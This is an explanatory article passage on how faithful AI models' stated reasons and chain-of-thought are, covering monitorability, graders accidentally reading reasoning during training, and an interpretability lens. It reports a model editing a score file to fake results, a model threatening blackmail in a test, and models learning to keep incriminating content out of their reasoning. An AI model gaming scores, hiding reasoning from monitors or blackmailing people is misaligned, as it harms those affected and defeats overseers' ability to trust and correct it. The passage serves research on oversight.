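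When a user asks a model afterwards why it gave an answer, the model writes the explanation in the same way as any other reply, and may give the reasons that people usually give for such an answer. For a doctor or loan officer, this explanation has roughly the same status as a post hoc explanation from a separate program, and needs the same kind of test. A user could repeat the original question without the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes.

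Some chatbots show a summary instead of the chain of thought. If the hint appears in one sentence out of 200, a fair summary could easily omit it. Young's rates come from open models whose full text anyone can read, so they don't apply to the summaries that users of commercial products see.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers use the term monitorability for how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. This is less demanding than faithfulness, because the text only has to contain enough evidence to reveal the misbehaviour. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this source of evidence valuable but "fragile".

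When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. This weakens one of OpenAI's grounds for reassurance, which it had given earlier that year in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

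OpenAI adds that its findings rest largely on tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes blunter language from the model card, which describes a "substantial decrease". Less frequent misbehaviour is welcome, but it doesn't make the remaining cases easier to find.

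A possible cause is that a more capable network needs fewer written steps. A network's design can also reduce the number of steps it writes. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass their internal values through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. The safety experts it interviewed worried that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read a model's reasoning, but they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to follow.

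Training can also make the written reasoning less reliable. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's output, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and deducts points for mentioning a leaked answer, the model can raise its score either by no longer using leaked answers or by using them without mentioning them. The grader can't distinguish between the two, so OpenAI tries to keep the reasoning hidden from graders. In its May 2026 post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI calls direct grading of the chain of thought one of the clearest risks to monitorability.

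The post was necessary because graders had seen the reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Two leading developers broke a rule they considered important without noticing at first, so an outsider can't assume that a model's reasoning text was free of this pressure.

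### Comparing stated reasons with internal values

OpenAI concludes that developers also need methods that don't rely on the chain of thought. One option is to examine the network's internal values. In July 2026 Anthropic published a way to translate some of them into words in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Take the vector $h_\ell$ that the network has computed for some token at an intermediate layer $\ell$.
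2. Calculate how a small change in this vector would change the vectors in the final layer, for the same token and all later ones. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
3. Average the effects over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

4. For a new vector, multiply by $J_\ell$ and apply the network's usual last step, which turns a vector into a score for every word in its vocabulary:

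$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr).$$

The result is a ranked list of words that this internal state tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging over many texts filters out words that the vector would produce only in one context.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered 8 without writing "spider", but the lens showed that word partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Like the exchange of side markers between chest X-rays, this replacement tests the suspected cause directly.

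In another swap, Claude's report did not match its behaviour. The researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage. When asked, Claude named the language as French, but when told to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The report and the continuation evidently drew on different internal information. The patterns that the lens can read account for less than a tenth of the network's internal activity, and the model is worse at reporting on the rest. An explanation in words may therefore describe deliberate steps accurately and still miss most of what produces the text.

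The lens can also reveal reasons that a model leaves out. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found material it could have used to blackmail an executive, but did not use it. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed these and related patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. An explanation that cited only ethical reasons for the original restraint would have been incomplete.

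Anthropic calls the lens imperfect. It works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Its output is a list of separate words that someone has to interpret. "Manipulation" could reflect a plan to deceive or a correct description of what the file now contains, and a reader can't tell which from the list alone. The published cases are selected examples, so they don't show how often the lens would raise a false alarm in everyday use.

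Jia and Mu's results are another reason to test readings by intervention, because they show that a probe can predict what a model will do without detecting what causes it. They trained probes to predict from internal values whether a model would ignore a planted error, correct it or follow it. The probes were right 99.9% of the time with labels that partly reflected the type of error planted, but only 75.0% of the time with better labels. Pushing the internal values along the direction that a probe had found did not change the model's behaviour. Pushing them along eight directions at the strongest setting changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.
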